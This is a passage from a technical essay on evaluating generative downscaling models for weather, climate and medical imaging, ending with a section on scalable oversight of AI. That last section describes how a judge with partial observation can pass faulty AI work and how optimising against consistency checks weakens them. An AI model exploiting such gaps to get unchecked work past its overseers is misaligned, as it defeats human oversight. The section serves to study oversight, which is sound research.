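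### When the calibration targets are synthetic or coarse

Conformal prediction guarantees only the error against the targets in the calibration sample. If a simulation supplies the targets, the bound says how far the output is likely to be from another simulated map. The distance to the real weather can be larger by as much as the simulation's own error:

$$|\text{output}-\text{truth}| \le |\text{output}-\text{simulation}| + |\text{simulation}-\text{truth}|.$$

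The calibration sample contains no information about the last term.

Synthetic inputs cause a related problem. For the images of the digestive tract, Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu used low-resolution inputs with artificially added noise. The guarantee holds for new images degraded in the same way. A real endoscope with a cheap sensor may blur and distort the image differently, and the errors could then exceed the bound more often.

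A conformal bound calibrated on coarse averages is valid for those averages but does not limit the error in individual pixels. Suppose an evaluator knows only the averages of 99 two-pixel cells. A generative model that always matches a cell's average has an error of 0 on all 99, so the conformal bound is also 0. This bound is valid for the next cell's average, even though both of that cell's pixels are off by 2 half of the time.

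A theorem by Adame and colleagues shows how quickly unsuitable calibration data weaken the guarantee. They consider images that leaked from the training data, but the result covers calibration images from any other distribution. If only $n_{\text{new}}$ of the $n$ images resemble the new case, the limit rises from $\alpha$ to

$$\alpha\,\frac{n+1}{n_{\text{new}}+1}.$$

If 79 of the 99 images are suitable, the limit is 1.25 times the intended one. With only one suitable image it is 50 times the intended one, so a limit of 0.1 becomes 5, which has no effect because the error cannot exceed 3.

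Statisticians can sometimes correct for a mismatch between the calibration sample and the new location by giving more weight to the calibration cases that resemble conditions there. If storms are rare in the sample but common in the new location, they can count each storm more heavily. This works if the same coarse input leads to the same range of fine detail in both places. Checking that requires measuring the fine detail in the new location, for instance with wind gauges on a few ridges. Those readings could also serve as calibration data for the wind at similar spots, but not for the wind map between the gauges.

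## How can fine-scale projections of a future climate be checked?

A fine-scale map of today's wind can be checked against gauges on a ridge, but nobody can yet measure the wind of 2080. Even simulations of past years are hard to check, because a climate model's simulated days do not correspond to real ones. Hurricane Katrina was in the Gulf of Mexico on 28 August 2005, but *Regional climate risk assessment from climate models using probabilistic machine learning* (Wan, Lopez-Gomez and colleagues, 2024) shows the winds for that date in two runs of a climate model, and neither contains the hurricane. The atmosphere is chaotic, so a simulation that began decades earlier has its own sequence of storms, however good the model is.

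Evaluators compare statistics, such as the average temperature in a valley or the number of heat waves in a decade. These cannot show whether the fine map for a simulated day fits the coarse map it came from. Shuffling a downscaler's January maps among the days would leave every place's January averages and extremes unchanged, even though most of the fine maps would no longer fit the coarse maps for their days.

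A good result on one statistic can also hide a bad one on another. *Generative climate downscaling enables high-resolution compound risk assessment by preserving multivariate dependencies* (Kutsuna, Ishizaki and colleagues, 2026) tested a diffusion model over Japan. The input was a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather whose days do match observed ones. The model reproduced the correlations between variables such as sunshine and temperature much better than interpolation with a standard bias correction did (an error of 0.0025 against 0.0114). But it was worse at finding severe droughts: its drought areas had an overlap of 0.20 with the observed ones, compared with 0.26 for interpolation, where 1 is perfect. The diffusion model's individual variables were too biased, and applying the same bias correction to its output raised the overlap to 0.32.

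A downscaler can pass every test on past weather and still get the future wrong, because the relation between coarse and fine weather can change. Suppose a slope is 4 °C colder than its grid cell's average when it has snow, and 1 °C colder when it is bare. If the slope had snow every January in the training period, the downscaler learns to subtract 4 °C from the cell's January average. If the cell then warms by 3 °C and the snow disappears, the slope warms by 6 °C, but the downscaler projects 3 °C of warming.

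### A simulated future with a known answer

A perfect-model test can reveal this kind of failure, because the evaluator knows the fine-scale future of a simulation. *CORDEX-ML-Bench* (Rampal, González-Abad and colleagues, 2026) used such a test to compare 40 model configurations from 13 institutions. Simulations from physics-based regional climate models served as the ground truth for the European Alps, New Zealand and Southern Africa. The researchers averaged the simulated temperature, humidity, winds and pressure patterns at three levels of the atmosphere onto a grid of about 200 km. The downscalers had to use these fields to produce daily rainfall and maximum temperature on a grid of about 10 km. The participating groups received the inputs for the test years but not the fine-scale results.

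The benchmark has two training periods. In one experiment, models train only on 1961–1980, as if they were learning from observations. In the other, they also train on 2080–2099 under a high-emission scenario. The test for both is how well they reproduce the change from 1981–2000 to 2041–2060. For a statistic $M$, such as the temperature of the hottest day of the year, the error in the change is

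$$\epsilon = \big(\hat M_{\text{future}}-\hat M_{\text{past}}\big)-\big(M_{\text{future}}-M_{\text{past}}\big),$$

where the hats mark the downscaler's output. A bias that stays the same in both periods cancels.

| Change by 2041–2060 | Regional simulations | Most models trained only on the past | Most models also trained on the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hottest day of the year | +2.3 to +2.7 °C | +1.5 to +2.0 °C | Within 0.1–0.3 °C of the simulation |
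| Rain on the wettest day of the year | +7 to +18% | +2 to +8% | About 5 percentage points more than without future training |

Nearly all models trained only on the past climate underestimated the change. One network projected a 2.6% decrease in extreme rain over New Zealand, where the simulation had an 18.5% increase. Some models overestimated it, such as a GAN that projected a 23% increase for Southern Africa instead of 18%. Training on the future climate mostly solved the problem for temperature, but most models still underestimated the change in extreme rain.

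The models whose training included future climate also had twice as many years of data. Rampal and colleagues think this explains only a small part of their advantage, because both versions of most models had similar scores on 1981–2000. That argument is weaker for extreme rain, because models need longer records to capture rainfall extremes, according to the CORDEX programme's review of machine learning, also by Rampal and colleagues. Training a version on 40 years of past climate would separate the effect of having more data from the effect of including future climate.

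The models trained on future data succeeded at interpolation, because the climate of 2041–2060 lies between their two training periods. The test does not show how well they would do in a climate warmer than any they had trained on.

The rankings are a bigger worry for anyone who can test only on the past, because they may not hold in a future climate. When models were trained only on the past, their temperature rankings changed greatly between the historical test and the future one, and some of the best models became some of the worst. The rainfall rankings were stable, but a stable ranking does not rule out an error that the models share, and nearly all of them underestimated the change in extreme rain.

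### Where generative models do better

Generative models had a clear advantage for rain. They were generally better at reproducing its extremes, its variation at different scales and the frequency of different amounts. For the average wettest day of the year in Southern Africa, the best-ranked diffusion model had a typical error of 12.5 mm, compared with 75 mm for a small regression network. But two versions of CorrDiff tended to underestimate heavy rain, even though one of them had a low error on individual days. Rampal and colleagues conclude that the daily error is a poor guide to overall skill, as one would expect, since blurred predictions score well on it.

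Several regression models were competitive for temperature. Temperature varies more smoothly than rain, and the coarse fields determine more of it, so a generative model has less to add.

The benchmark also provides little evidence that generative models extrapolate better. The highest-ranked ones underestimated warming too when trained only on past data. One GAN underestimated it even after training on future data, projecting that the hottest day in New Zealand would warm by 1.4 °C instead of 2.3 °C. The overall ranking leaves out the change in climate because changes in extreme rain depend on a few chance storms, which makes the score noisy. A planner who picks the top-ranked model could therefore get one that is poor at projecting the change in climate they need to plan for.

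### What a simulated reality leaves out

To score perfectly on the benchmark, a model must reproduce the regional models' biases, such as thunderstorms that intensify too slowly in a warmer climate. The inputs are also idealised, because coarse fields made by averaging a fine simulation keep traces of its fine structure and match its weather exactly. In practice, users start from a global climate model, whose large-scale weather differs from the regional model's, so Rampal and colleagues expect larger errors. Their published results also cover only one global model per region, although earlier work found that some good models get much worse when the global model changes. The benchmark includes data for testing both problems, but its first results do not cover either of them or ensemble calibration.

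The test is therefore most useful for checking a training procedure. If a model trained on 20 past years fails to predict a simulated future, there is little reason to trust one trained the same way on 20 years of observations. Training on simulations of the future reduces this problem, but the result then depends on the regional model being right.

### Learning from real weather without matched days

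Wan and colleagues developed GenFocal to learn fine detail from real weather, even though real days have no matching days in the climate simulation. It first corrects the climate model's coarse maps and then adds fine detail to them.

The sharpening step can use matched pairs because both halves come from ERA5. The researchers average ERA5 to daily maps with a spacing of 1.5 degrees (about 165 km) and train a diffusion model to restore two-hourly maps with a spacing of 0.25 degrees (about 28 km). The correction step uses flow matching, with paths that start from a simulated map instead of random noise and lead to the averaged ERA5 map for the same date. The two maps show different weather, so the network learns an average direction of travel rather than how to turn one map into the other. Following that direction turns the simulated maps, as a group, into maps with the statistics of real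 ones.

Different rules for turning simulated days into realistic ones can match the same statistics. Suppose the climate model's wind is 4 or 6 m/s, equally often, while the real wind is 5 or 7 m/s, also equally often. One rule adds 1 m/s, and another turns 4 into 7 and 6 into 5. Both reproduce the past statistics. But if the share of 6 m/s days in the climate model rises from 50% to 60%, the share of 7 m/s days rises to 60% under the first rule and falls to 40% under the second. Flow matching would not choose the second rule for a single number, because its paths cannot cross, but there are many more ways to match the statistics of maps with thousands of numbers.

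Developers can catch some of these errors by comparing the output's long-term changes with the climate model's. *Generative Unsupervised Downscaling of Climate Models via Domain Alignment* (Keisler, Oueslati and colleagues, 2026) compares output for wind over France with ERA5's statistics for 2000–2020 and with the climate model's changes up to 2100. Dual FM, which uses two flow-matching models, had more realistic spatial patterns than simple statistical corrections but distorted the climate model's changes. A simple correction of each variable at each place preserved those changes well.

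SerpentFlow takes the large patterns from a climate model and generates only the smaller ones. Taking the model's patterns down to 300 km, rather than 1,200 km, preserved more of the model's changes but made the maps less like observations. Comparing the maps with the climate model checks only the coarse change, so it cannot show whether the warming within one of the model's grid cells is on the right slopes.

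### GenFocal's results for 2010–2019

Wan and colleagues trained GenFocal on data from 1980–1999, tuned it on 2000–2009 and tested it on 2010–2019. They compared it with two established methods, BCSD and STAR-ESDM. BCSD corrects each variable separately at each place and takes the variation within a day from a randomly chosen past day. STAR-ESDM is newer and was recommended for the US Fifth National Climate Assessment. The table gives the average error in the 99th percentile of summer weather across the contiguous United States. The heat index combines temperature and humidity into a perceived temperature.

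| Quantity | GenFocal | BCSD | STAR-ESDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature (°C) | 0.61 | 0.77 | 1.04 |
| Heat index (°C) | 0.68 | 1.05 | 1.52 |
| Relative humidity (percentage points) | 1.9 | 13.7 | 13.0 |
| Wind speed (m/s) | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Sea-level pressure (Pa) | 78 | 68 | 68 |

GenFocal did best when several variables had to be consistent with each other, but BCSD was better for wind, and both older methods, BCSD and STAR-ESDM, were better for pressure. For long heat waves, GenFocal's average bias in the number of five-day periods with a heat index above about 32 °C every day was 44% lower than BCSD's and 57% lower than STAR-ESDM's.

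When the researchers replaced the flow-matching step with a simple correction for each variable, the humidity error rose only to 2.5 points, but the heat-index error rose to 1.01 °C, almost as high as BCSD's. The diffusion step therefore accounts for most of the improvement in extreme humidity, and the flow-matching step accounts for most of the improvement in the heat index.

The cyclone results need more caution. The original climate simulations contain too few tropical cyclones in the North Atlantic. GenFocal's output has about as many as ERA5, with similar tracks and landfalls. But the low-pressure centres in the output were too weak for the software that detects cyclones, so the researchers deepened every pressure $P$ below 1,010 hPa by a factor $K$:

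$$P^* = 1010 - K(1010 - P).$$

The researchers chose the $K$ that best matched the number, length and lifetime of cyclones in the training period. GenFocal needed the smallest adjustment, with a $K$ of 1.67, which turns a low of 980 hPa into one of 960 hPa. The other downscaling methods needed 5, and the climate model needed 10. The right number of storms in 2010–2019 is partly a result of this tuning on earlier years. The storms' locations are better evidence, because the researchers did not tune $K$ to match them. BCSD and STAR-ESDM produced cyclone tracks over the Sahara, while GenFocal's map of tracks closely resembled ERA5's.

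### How much ten years can say about rare events

Suppose ten hurricanes hit a coast during the test decade. If hurricanes arrive independently, that number is compatible with a long-term average of about 5 to 18 per decade. GenFocal produced 800 versions of the decade. These give a very precise estimate of the model's own average, but they do not narrow the range for the real average because only one decade was observed.

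Observations are almost useless for checking projections of rarer events. A once-in-a-century storm has about a 10% chance of occurring in ten years. In a model that makes such storms twice as common, the chance is 18%, so a decade without one is unsurprising in either case.

Even the 99th percentile of summer heat is estimated from little data. Ten summers have 920 days, so the hottest 1% is about nine days' worth of values at each place, perhaps from only two or three heat waves. Combining many places helps only partly, because one heat wave can cover several states. Comparisons between methods are somewhat more reliable than the absolute errors, since every method is tested on the same decade.

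The decade is also a mild test of extrapolation, because its midpoint is 25 years after that of the training period, while some of GenFocal's projections extend to 2083. Wan and colleagues assume that the relation between coarse and fine weather does not change over time, which would be false for the snowy slope. Developers could make the test harder by withholding the hottest summers from training, but they would still have no observations of the future climate.

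### When a generative model agrees with a physical one

Wan and colleagues checked GenFocal's future projections against those of WRF, a physics-based regional model, in cities of the western United States. Both used output from the same global model, CESM2. They projected similar changes between 2020 and 2080 in the hottest tenth of summer days, with weak warming in coastal San Diego and much stronger warming in inland cities such as Phoenix. BCSD and STAR-ESDM projected nearly the same warming everywhere.

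Agreement between GenFocal and WRF can come from a shared error, as in triple collocation. If CESM2 warms the whole West by 1 °C too much, the two can agree perfectly and both be wrong by 1 °C. They also share corrections based on ERA5.

Such comparisons can be defended because a physical model has an independent source of information about local change. WRF calculates how air moves and exchanges heat using laws that also hold in a warmer climate, so it relies less on past relationships between coarse and fine weather. GenFocal was not trained on WRF's output, so their agreement on the contrast between coast and interior is evidence for that contrast, especially since two other methods using the same global model missed it. The evidence would be much weaker if GenFocal had learned from WRF, because a network trained to copy a regional model should agree with it.

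The comparison with regional models is not fully independent, because these models represent clouds and turbulence with approximate formulas that scientists have adjusted to the present climate. The comparison also covers only temperature in 11 cities, so it cannot support GenFocal's wind or humidity projections.

The evidence for future cyclones is more mixed. GenFocal and RAFT, a separate cyclone model, both project more landfalls on the US East Coast by the 2050s. But RAFT projects a lower risk in the Northeast, and GenFocal does not. Wan and colleagues suggest that RAFT may be wrong there because it assumes that cyclones will keep forming in the same places. That is plausible, but an evaluator who counts the agreement in GenFocal's favour should also count the disagreement against it. Wan and colleagues also show changes in cyclone strength only where the changes are statistically significant.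 With 800 projections, this test excludes chance differences between simulated decades, but not errors in CESM2 or GenFocal.

### How practitioners judge readiness

In the CORDEX review, Rampal and colleagues say that performing well with coarsened regional simulations is not enough to make a model fit for purpose. They want developers to test a model on warmer periods, with inputs taken directly from a global model, and with a global model it was not trained on. They also want the projected change to be assessed separately.

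Several studies in the review found that models trained directly on global-model inputs learn to compensate for the biases of one global model, and then transfer less well to another than models trained on coarsened regional simulations. A developer might train on global-model inputs because users will have those, but this may make the model do worse on tests that use a different global model.

In their review, Rampal and colleagues are cautiously positive about networks that imitate regional models. One diffusion model trained on UK simulations captured the main changes in daily rain, including rain heavy enough to fall on only one day in a thousand, though with some error in their size. For extremes in general, however, the reviewers consider the evidence too limited for an overall conclusion. Most downscalers treat each day separately, so they may miss how soil that has dried out over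 several weeks makes a heat wave worse.

They see machine learning as a complement to physical models, which are still needed to simulate new climates and produce training data. They also want the standard of evidence to depend on how the network's output is used. For example, they propose running a fast network on many global models to choose which ones to downscale with a physical model. A mistake in that choice would waste computing time, whereas an engineer who sizes a dam from the network's rainfall maps needs the extremes to be right.

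## Which wrong outputs pass which checks?

Wind maps, brain scans and climate projections each need their own set of checks, but the two-pixel cell is simple enough to go through nearly all of them. Its pixels are $m+d$ and $m-d$, the input gives only $m$, and $d$ is $+1$ or $-1$ equally often. Every output that agrees with the input amounts to a guess $\hat d$. Consider five:

- The average always returns $\hat d = 0$.
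- The constant guess always returns $+1$.
- The random sampler draws $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability.
- The sampler with a clue also receives a hint, such as an unreliable wind direction, that points to the right slope 75% of the time. It follows the hint in 75% of its members.
- The truth returns $d$.

### Five outputs for one cell

The scores below are averages over many cells, with many ensemble members for each cell. Squared error and CRPS are for one pixel.

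| Output | Agrees with input | Fine-scale power (real: 1) | Squared error of one member | CRPS | Calibrated | Correlation of one member with $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Yes | 0 | 1 | 1 | No | Undefined |
| Constant guess | Yes | 1 | 2 | 1 | No | Undefined |
| Random sampler | Yes | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | Yes | 0 |
| Sampler with a clue | Yes | 1 | 1.5 | 0.375 | Yes | 0.25 |
| Truth | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes | 1 |

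All five outputs agree with the input because $\hat d$ cancels when the two pixels are averaged. The power is $\hat d^2$, so only the average fails the spectral check. The average and the constant guess have no correlation because their $\hat d$ never varies.

The CRPS is the mean error of a member minus half the mean difference between two members. The average is always off by 1 and its members never differ, so it scores 1. The constant guess is off by 0 or 2 equally often and its members never differ either, so it also scores 1. The random sampler's members have the same mean error, but two of them differ by 2 half of the time. Their mean difference is therefore 1, and the score is $1-0.5=0.5$.

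With the clue, a member matches the truth if the clue is right and the member follows it, or if the clue is wrong and the member ignores it:

$$0.75\times0.75 + 0.25\times0.25 = 0.625.$$

The other 37.5% of members are off by 2, so the mean error is 0.75. Two members differ with probability $2\times0.75\times0.25=0.375$, so their mean difference is also 0.75. The CRPS is the mean error minus half the mean difference, or $0.75-0.375=0.375$. The correlation is the share of members that match minus the share that don't, or $0.625-0.375=0.25$.

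An evaluator who never learns $d$ for any particular cell can still reject two of the outputs. The average has no fine-scale power, and the constant guess puts the stronger wind on the left in every cell, but in long-run records it would be there only half the time. The other three have the same statistics as real cells, so telling them apart requires measurements inside some of the cells the model was run on. Squared error is a poor choice for that comparison because it ranks the average above the sampler with a clue, the only one of the four wrong outputs that contains any information about $d$.

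### Calibration and recovery

Across the ensemble, the random sampler gives each slope a 50% chance of the strong wind, which is exactly what the input supports. But each member is a sharp map with the strong wind on one slope, and nothing on the map shows that the slope was chosen at random, so a member shown alone presents invented detail as fact. The sampler is therefore calibrated without achieving recovery, which would require the detail in its output to belong to this cell.

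Conversely, a model can be informative but overconfident. If it always follows the clue, with no spread, its correlation with $d$ is 0.5, twice that of a member from the calibrated sampler, but it is wrong a quarter of the time. Its CRPS is $0.25\times2=0.5$, the same as the random sampler's, so CRPS alone doesn't distinguish this model from a calibrated one whose outputs carry no information about $d$.

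Statisticians can separate the two. Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, split the score into three parts:

$$\text{CRPS} = \text{miscalibration} - \text{discrimination} + \text{uncertainty}.$$

The score equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. Uncertainty is the score of a forecast that always gives the long-run frequencies, here 0.5. Miscalibration is how much the score would improve if each forecast were replaced by what tends to happen after it. Discrimination is how much better that corrected forecast scores than the long-run frequencies. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) uses the same split for yes-or-no events such as solar flares. For the random sampler, the sum is $0-0+0.5$. For the model that always follows the clue, correcting its certainty to 75% would lower its score from 0.5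 to 0.375, so the sum is $0.125-0.125+0.5$.

In *MUNDO*, Delefosse, Tavernier and colleagues (2026) found something similar in a larger system. Their model fills in missing time steps, for example hourly weather from daily averages. For a simulated turbulent fluid, they compared a version that generates 32 steps at once with one that works in five stages. The staged version was better calibrated: the share of true values inside its intervals was off by 2 percentage points on average, compared with 9.5 for the other version. But its CRPS was 23% worse. Since the uncertainty term is the same for both, the staged version presumably lost more in discrimination than it gained in calibration.

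When an ensemble is calibrated, the truth behaves like one more member, so members match each other as often as they match the truth. Someone who has only the ensemble can then use agreement between members to judge how much of the detail to believe. In the sampler with a clue, for example, two members for the same cell match 62.5% of the time, exactly as often as a member matches the truth. Without calibration, agreement is not a guide to accuracy, since the constant guess always agrees with itself but is right half of the time. Similarly, the MRI outputs agreed with one another but fitted a stranger as well as the patient.

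*HiRO-ACE* (Perkins, Kwa and colleagues, 2025) includes a cyclone for which the ensemble passes a calibration check even though at least one member is unphysical. The paper's model turns rain and wind on a 100 km grid into 3 km rain maps, with a physics-based simulation as the reference. For this cyclone, over the Philippines, the model generated 128 members, and the reference rain fell outside the ensemble's 95% range at only 5% of locations, as it should. Yet no member had a perfect ring of heavy rain around the eye, and one of the three shown has two rain maxima at the storm's centre, which is unphysical. One storm is weak evidence that the ensemble is calibrated in general, and even much more testing of the ensemble would not make that member a good picture of the storm.

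### When developers train on the check

Developers now train models on many of these scores, which were originally used to judge finished models. Lang and colleagues list several global weather models that learn by minimising the CRPS, and EnScale learns by minimising the energy score. Other models, including Shah and colleagues' wind model, add a penalty based on the power spectrum.

Suppose the network that returns the average is also penalized during training by $(\hat d^2-1)^2$ for having the wrong power. If the penalty is heavy enough, the network can avoid it by always returning $+1$. It then passes the spectral check perfectly, having failed it completely before, but its squared error doubles and it has learned nothing about $d$. Once a model is trained to match the spectrum, a realistic spectrum mainly shows that the training worked, rather than suggesting that the model has captured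 something about how fine detail arises.

How easily a wrong output passes depends on the penalty. One version, used in *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026), scores only the strength of each wave, not the position of its crests. Another scores strength and position together, so it also penalizes a wave in the wrong place.

Perkins and colleagues trained ACE2S, the 100 km global model that supplies their rain maps, on a spectral score. Its predecessor had only a third of the correct power in rain at the smallest scales, and ACE2S has nearly the correct amount. But they also chose the final version partly by its rain spectrum at the finest scale. Because both training and selection targeted the spectrum, the close match is weaker evidence for the model than the same match would be in the global model of Zhdanov and colleagues, which was trained on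 the CRPS alone.

Training a model to do well on one check can also cause errors that show up on another. When the spectral score made up 90% of the training loss, ACE2S produced specks of light rain over deserts, which Perkins and colleagues could see in maps of average rainfall. Reducing the share to 10% removed the specks. Early versions that used a different kind of input noise produced random fuzz near the poles, which did not show up in the power spectrum.

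Scoring a model with the CRPS at each place separately misses a different kind of error, in how places vary together. *WeatherNext 3* says that training this way lets the model "cheat" on that joint variation. Individual ensemble members contain faint hexagons that match the network's computational mesh. In the station forecasts, each member is also warmer or colder than the ensemble average across the whole globe, and this offset jumps every six hours when the model draws new noise. A member that is slightly too warm is still a reasonable guess at any one station, so the offset barely affects the training score. But because all the stations share the offset, the ensemble would give too wide a range for heating demand summed across a continent. The ensemble's medians and other percentiles are largely free of these patterns, so a forecast of the chance of frost in one town is little affected.

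This kind of training can also produce too much or too little fine detail. *High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched-Grid* (2025) reports substantial small-scale noise after training on the CRPS alone, and adding a spectral term reduced the noise but did not remove it. *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* describes a tendency toward too little fine-scale energy. Both errors are consistent with Lang and colleagues' finding that the CRPS constrains small scales poorly.

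Consistency with the input is the extreme case, because developers can impose it. On a simplified model of the atmosphere, Delefosse and colleagues compared *MUNDO*, whose outputs always match the input, with two flow-based models whose outputs did not. After they corrected the flow-based models' outputs to match the input exactly, both models passed the check, but their CRPS hardly changed.

### Why a held-out score still counts

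There is a good reply to this worry. A spectrum has many wrong outputs that match it perfectly, but the CRPS at one pixel does not. Suppose the stronger wind is really on the left with probability $q$, given everything the model sees, and the model states a probability $p$. Its expected CRPS on a new cell is

$$2q(1-p)^2 + 2(1-q)p^2 = 2q(1-q) + 2(p-q)^2.$$

The expected score is lowest only at $p=q$, which makes the score strictly proper. The model can improve its expected score on new cells only by stating a probability closer to the right one or by finding a better clue. Both are real improvements, even if the developer trained the model on the same formula.

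The score has to be computed on new data, though. If the clue happened to be right in 90% of the training cells but is right in only 75% of cells in general, the network learns to follow it in 90% of members. Its CRPS is then 0.18 on the training cells and 0.42 on new ones, where following the clue in 75% of members would have given 0.375. The score is worse on new cells because the clue is right less often there and the network is overconfident in it.

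Weather models show the same problem. In *Proper Scoring Rule-based Diffusion for Probabilistic Weather Forecasting* (2026), training a CRPS-based model for 100 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 50 did not produce a better version, because the model overfitted. The developers of WeatherNext 3 found that such a model sets its spread according to its skill on the training data, which is better than its skill on new weather. They therefore switch off random parts of the network. All ensemble members share the same switched-off parts during training, but each gets its own in a real forecast, which widens the ensemble. The model of Zhdanov and colleagues was trained on a score that rewards the right spread, but it still had too little at medium range, with a spread-skill ratio of 0.83. A check can therefore be informative even after a model has trained on it, because the model can still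 fail it.

The reply covers only what the score measures, however.

 

*Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* points out that the CRPS summed over many locations is not strictly proper for the map as a whole. The energy score of the whole map is strictly proper, but it is only weakly sensitive to fine detail. When Delefosse and colleagues trained the single-step version of *MUNDO* on the energy score alone to reconstruct simulated waves, its output had 2.97 times the true power at the finest scale. Adding a variogram term reduced this ratio to 1.08. The CRPS improved by only about 5%, from 0.0866 to 0.0828, so that score alone would have given little sign of the threefold error in fine-scale power.

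Held-out data also lose some of their independence when developers use them to choose between versions of a model. Perkins and colleagues selected their 3 km rain model by how well it reproduced the frequency of extreme rain in 76 global snapshots from 2023, and they report that frequency for the same year. Good agreement is therefore weaker evidence that the model is accurate. The remaining error is more convincing, because they had selected for this part of the distribution and the model's rain at the 99.9999th percentile still reached only 78% of the reference.

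A proper score also rewards closeness to the reference, which may be the data the model was trained to match. WeatherNext 3 makes separate rain forecasts in the style of two satellite-based products, IMERG and PARDIG. The IMERG forecasts score better than the PARDIG forecasts against IMERG, but worse against ground-based radar in the United States and about the same against rain gauges. Someone who needs forecasts that match radar would therefore choose the wrong ones by testing only against IMERG.

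The most useful evidence comes from measures that played no part in training or selection. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) trained a model, FGN, only on the CRPS at single places, and it still predicted cyclone tracks skilfully. Because a cyclone spans many places, this was evidence of a skill that training had not directly rewarded. WeatherNext 3 builds on FGN but also learns cyclone positions from historical records, so its track errors now measure how well it predicts held-out examples of something it was trained on. Its wind forecasts at weather stations are a more independent test, because it never trained on station winds. The CRPS of those forecasts improved by about 5% at short range, compared with up to 30% for temperature, which it did learn from stations. Noise in the wind readings accounts for some of the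 difference.

Keeping a check out of training can mean forgoing an improvement, since adding a variogram term made the single-step version of *MUNDO* better on both the variogram and the spectrum. Developers can train on one measure and test on a related one, as Delefosse and colleagues did with these two. The two overlap, but the spectrum still revealed a problem in the staged version, where adding the same variogram term at the first stage of training raised the excess power at the finest scale from 2.15 to 2.78 times the truth.

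## What does this teach about overseeing AI whose work exceeds its judges?

People now give AI systems work that nobody can check in full, such as a large program, a long legal analysis or a forecast for 2030. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why people struggle to judge such work. Models write longer and longer chains of reasoning, which take more effort to read, and on expert-level tasks the judges may need another model's help to find mistakes. Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let people supervise this work. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) distinguishes between the goal of training models so that honesty is their best strategy and the goal of catching false statements while a model is in use.

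### A judge as a sensor network

A judge who can check only part of an answer is like a network of weather stations, which samples only part of a field. Let $x$ be a piece of work and $J(x)$ everything that the judge can observe about it, such as whether a program passes its tests. If a correct program $x$ and a faulty one $x'$ have

$$J(x) = J(x'),$$

the judge has to grade them the same and is wrong about one of them. $J$ plays the part of the forward operator, and all the plausible programs with the same $J(x)$ form a feasible set. A judge who sees only the average of a two-pixel cell has to accept both orders of the pixels.

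Checking a sample of the work shows how good it is on average, but not whether a particular unchecked part is right. Suppose a report contains 1,000 claims, of which ten are false, and the judge checks 50 at random. There is about a 60% chance that all 50 are true. If they are, the judge can conclude that probably no more than about 6% of the report's claims are false, but cannot vouch for any particular one of the other 950. A sample that isn't random may also be skewed. Weather stations cluster at airports, and judges may similarly prefer claims that are easy to look up, which could be the ones a model most often gets right.

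The parallel with maps and scans is an inference from this shared structure, not a finding of the oversight literature. That literature links its methods to software testing, theorems about juries and the grading of doctors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) comes closest to making a link with weather research. It measures how many independent opinions a panel of AI judges contains, and cites a 1999 paper by Bretherton and colleagues on counting the independent values in a climate field.

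### Consistency without an answer key

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed testing whether a model's answers to related questions are consistent with each other. One system they tested was Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program that rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). In a position without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't affect the game, so the rating should stay the same. In 200,000 such positions, the rating changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning, but the estimate fell to 0% after the move Leela had recommended.

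The researchers also asked GPT-4, then a leading language model, for forecasts. Its probabilities for an event and for the opposite event should add up to 100%, but the sum was off by more than 20 percentage points in 10.9% of cases. GPT-3.5-turbo refused bail to 78 of 1,560 defendants but would have released those 78 if their criminal records had been worse.

Such a check resembles comparing a downscaled map with its coarse input. It can prove that something is wrong but not that anything is right, as Fluri and colleagues acknowledge. The logical check is weaker in one way, because forecasts only have to agree with one another, while the map has to agree with a measurement. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues point out in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes several of their checks.

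AI evaluators can create new test cases to look for failures, which gives them more freedom than meteorologists, who cannot put up a new weather station for every doubtful gust. Fluri and colleagues used a search algorithm to find chess positions that made the chess engine Leela's ratings as inconsistent as possible. It found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did.

Paleka and colleagues tested whether consistent forecasters are also accurate ones. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). One of their ten checks requires that

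$$F(P)\,F(Q \mid P) = F(P \text{ and } Q),$$

where $F$ is the forecast probability. If rain has a probability of 50%, and a flood has a probability of 20% given rain, then rain with a flood must get 10%. Violations of this rule had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. For the simpler rule about opposite events, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. Better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so the researchers also looked at error rates on a general knowledge test, which had correlations of only 0.55 and 0.38. The best checks therefore seem to measure more than general ability, although the experiment included few forecasters.

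The correlation is less useful once someone optimises for the check. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy one rule, the forecasts became more consistent with that rule, but not reliably more consistent with other rules or more accurate. Fluri and colleagues had seen a similar effect when they prompted GPT-4 to consider the opposite of each question. Large violations of the rule about opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but large differences between answers to paraphrased questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Weather models behave similarly when they are trained to match a spectrum.

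### From easy tasks to hard ones

Wald's protocol tests a method on a coarser version of the problem and assumes the result holds at the finer scale. Overseers make a similar assumption when they train or test a model on tasks with known answers and then trust it on harder ones. When the model does succeed on the harder tasks, researchers call this "easy-to-hard generalisation".

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured how far it reaches. They estimated the difficulty of questions in six datasets from the results of thousands of language models, using a formula from educational testing. A model of ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $\beta$ correctly with probability

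$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}.$$

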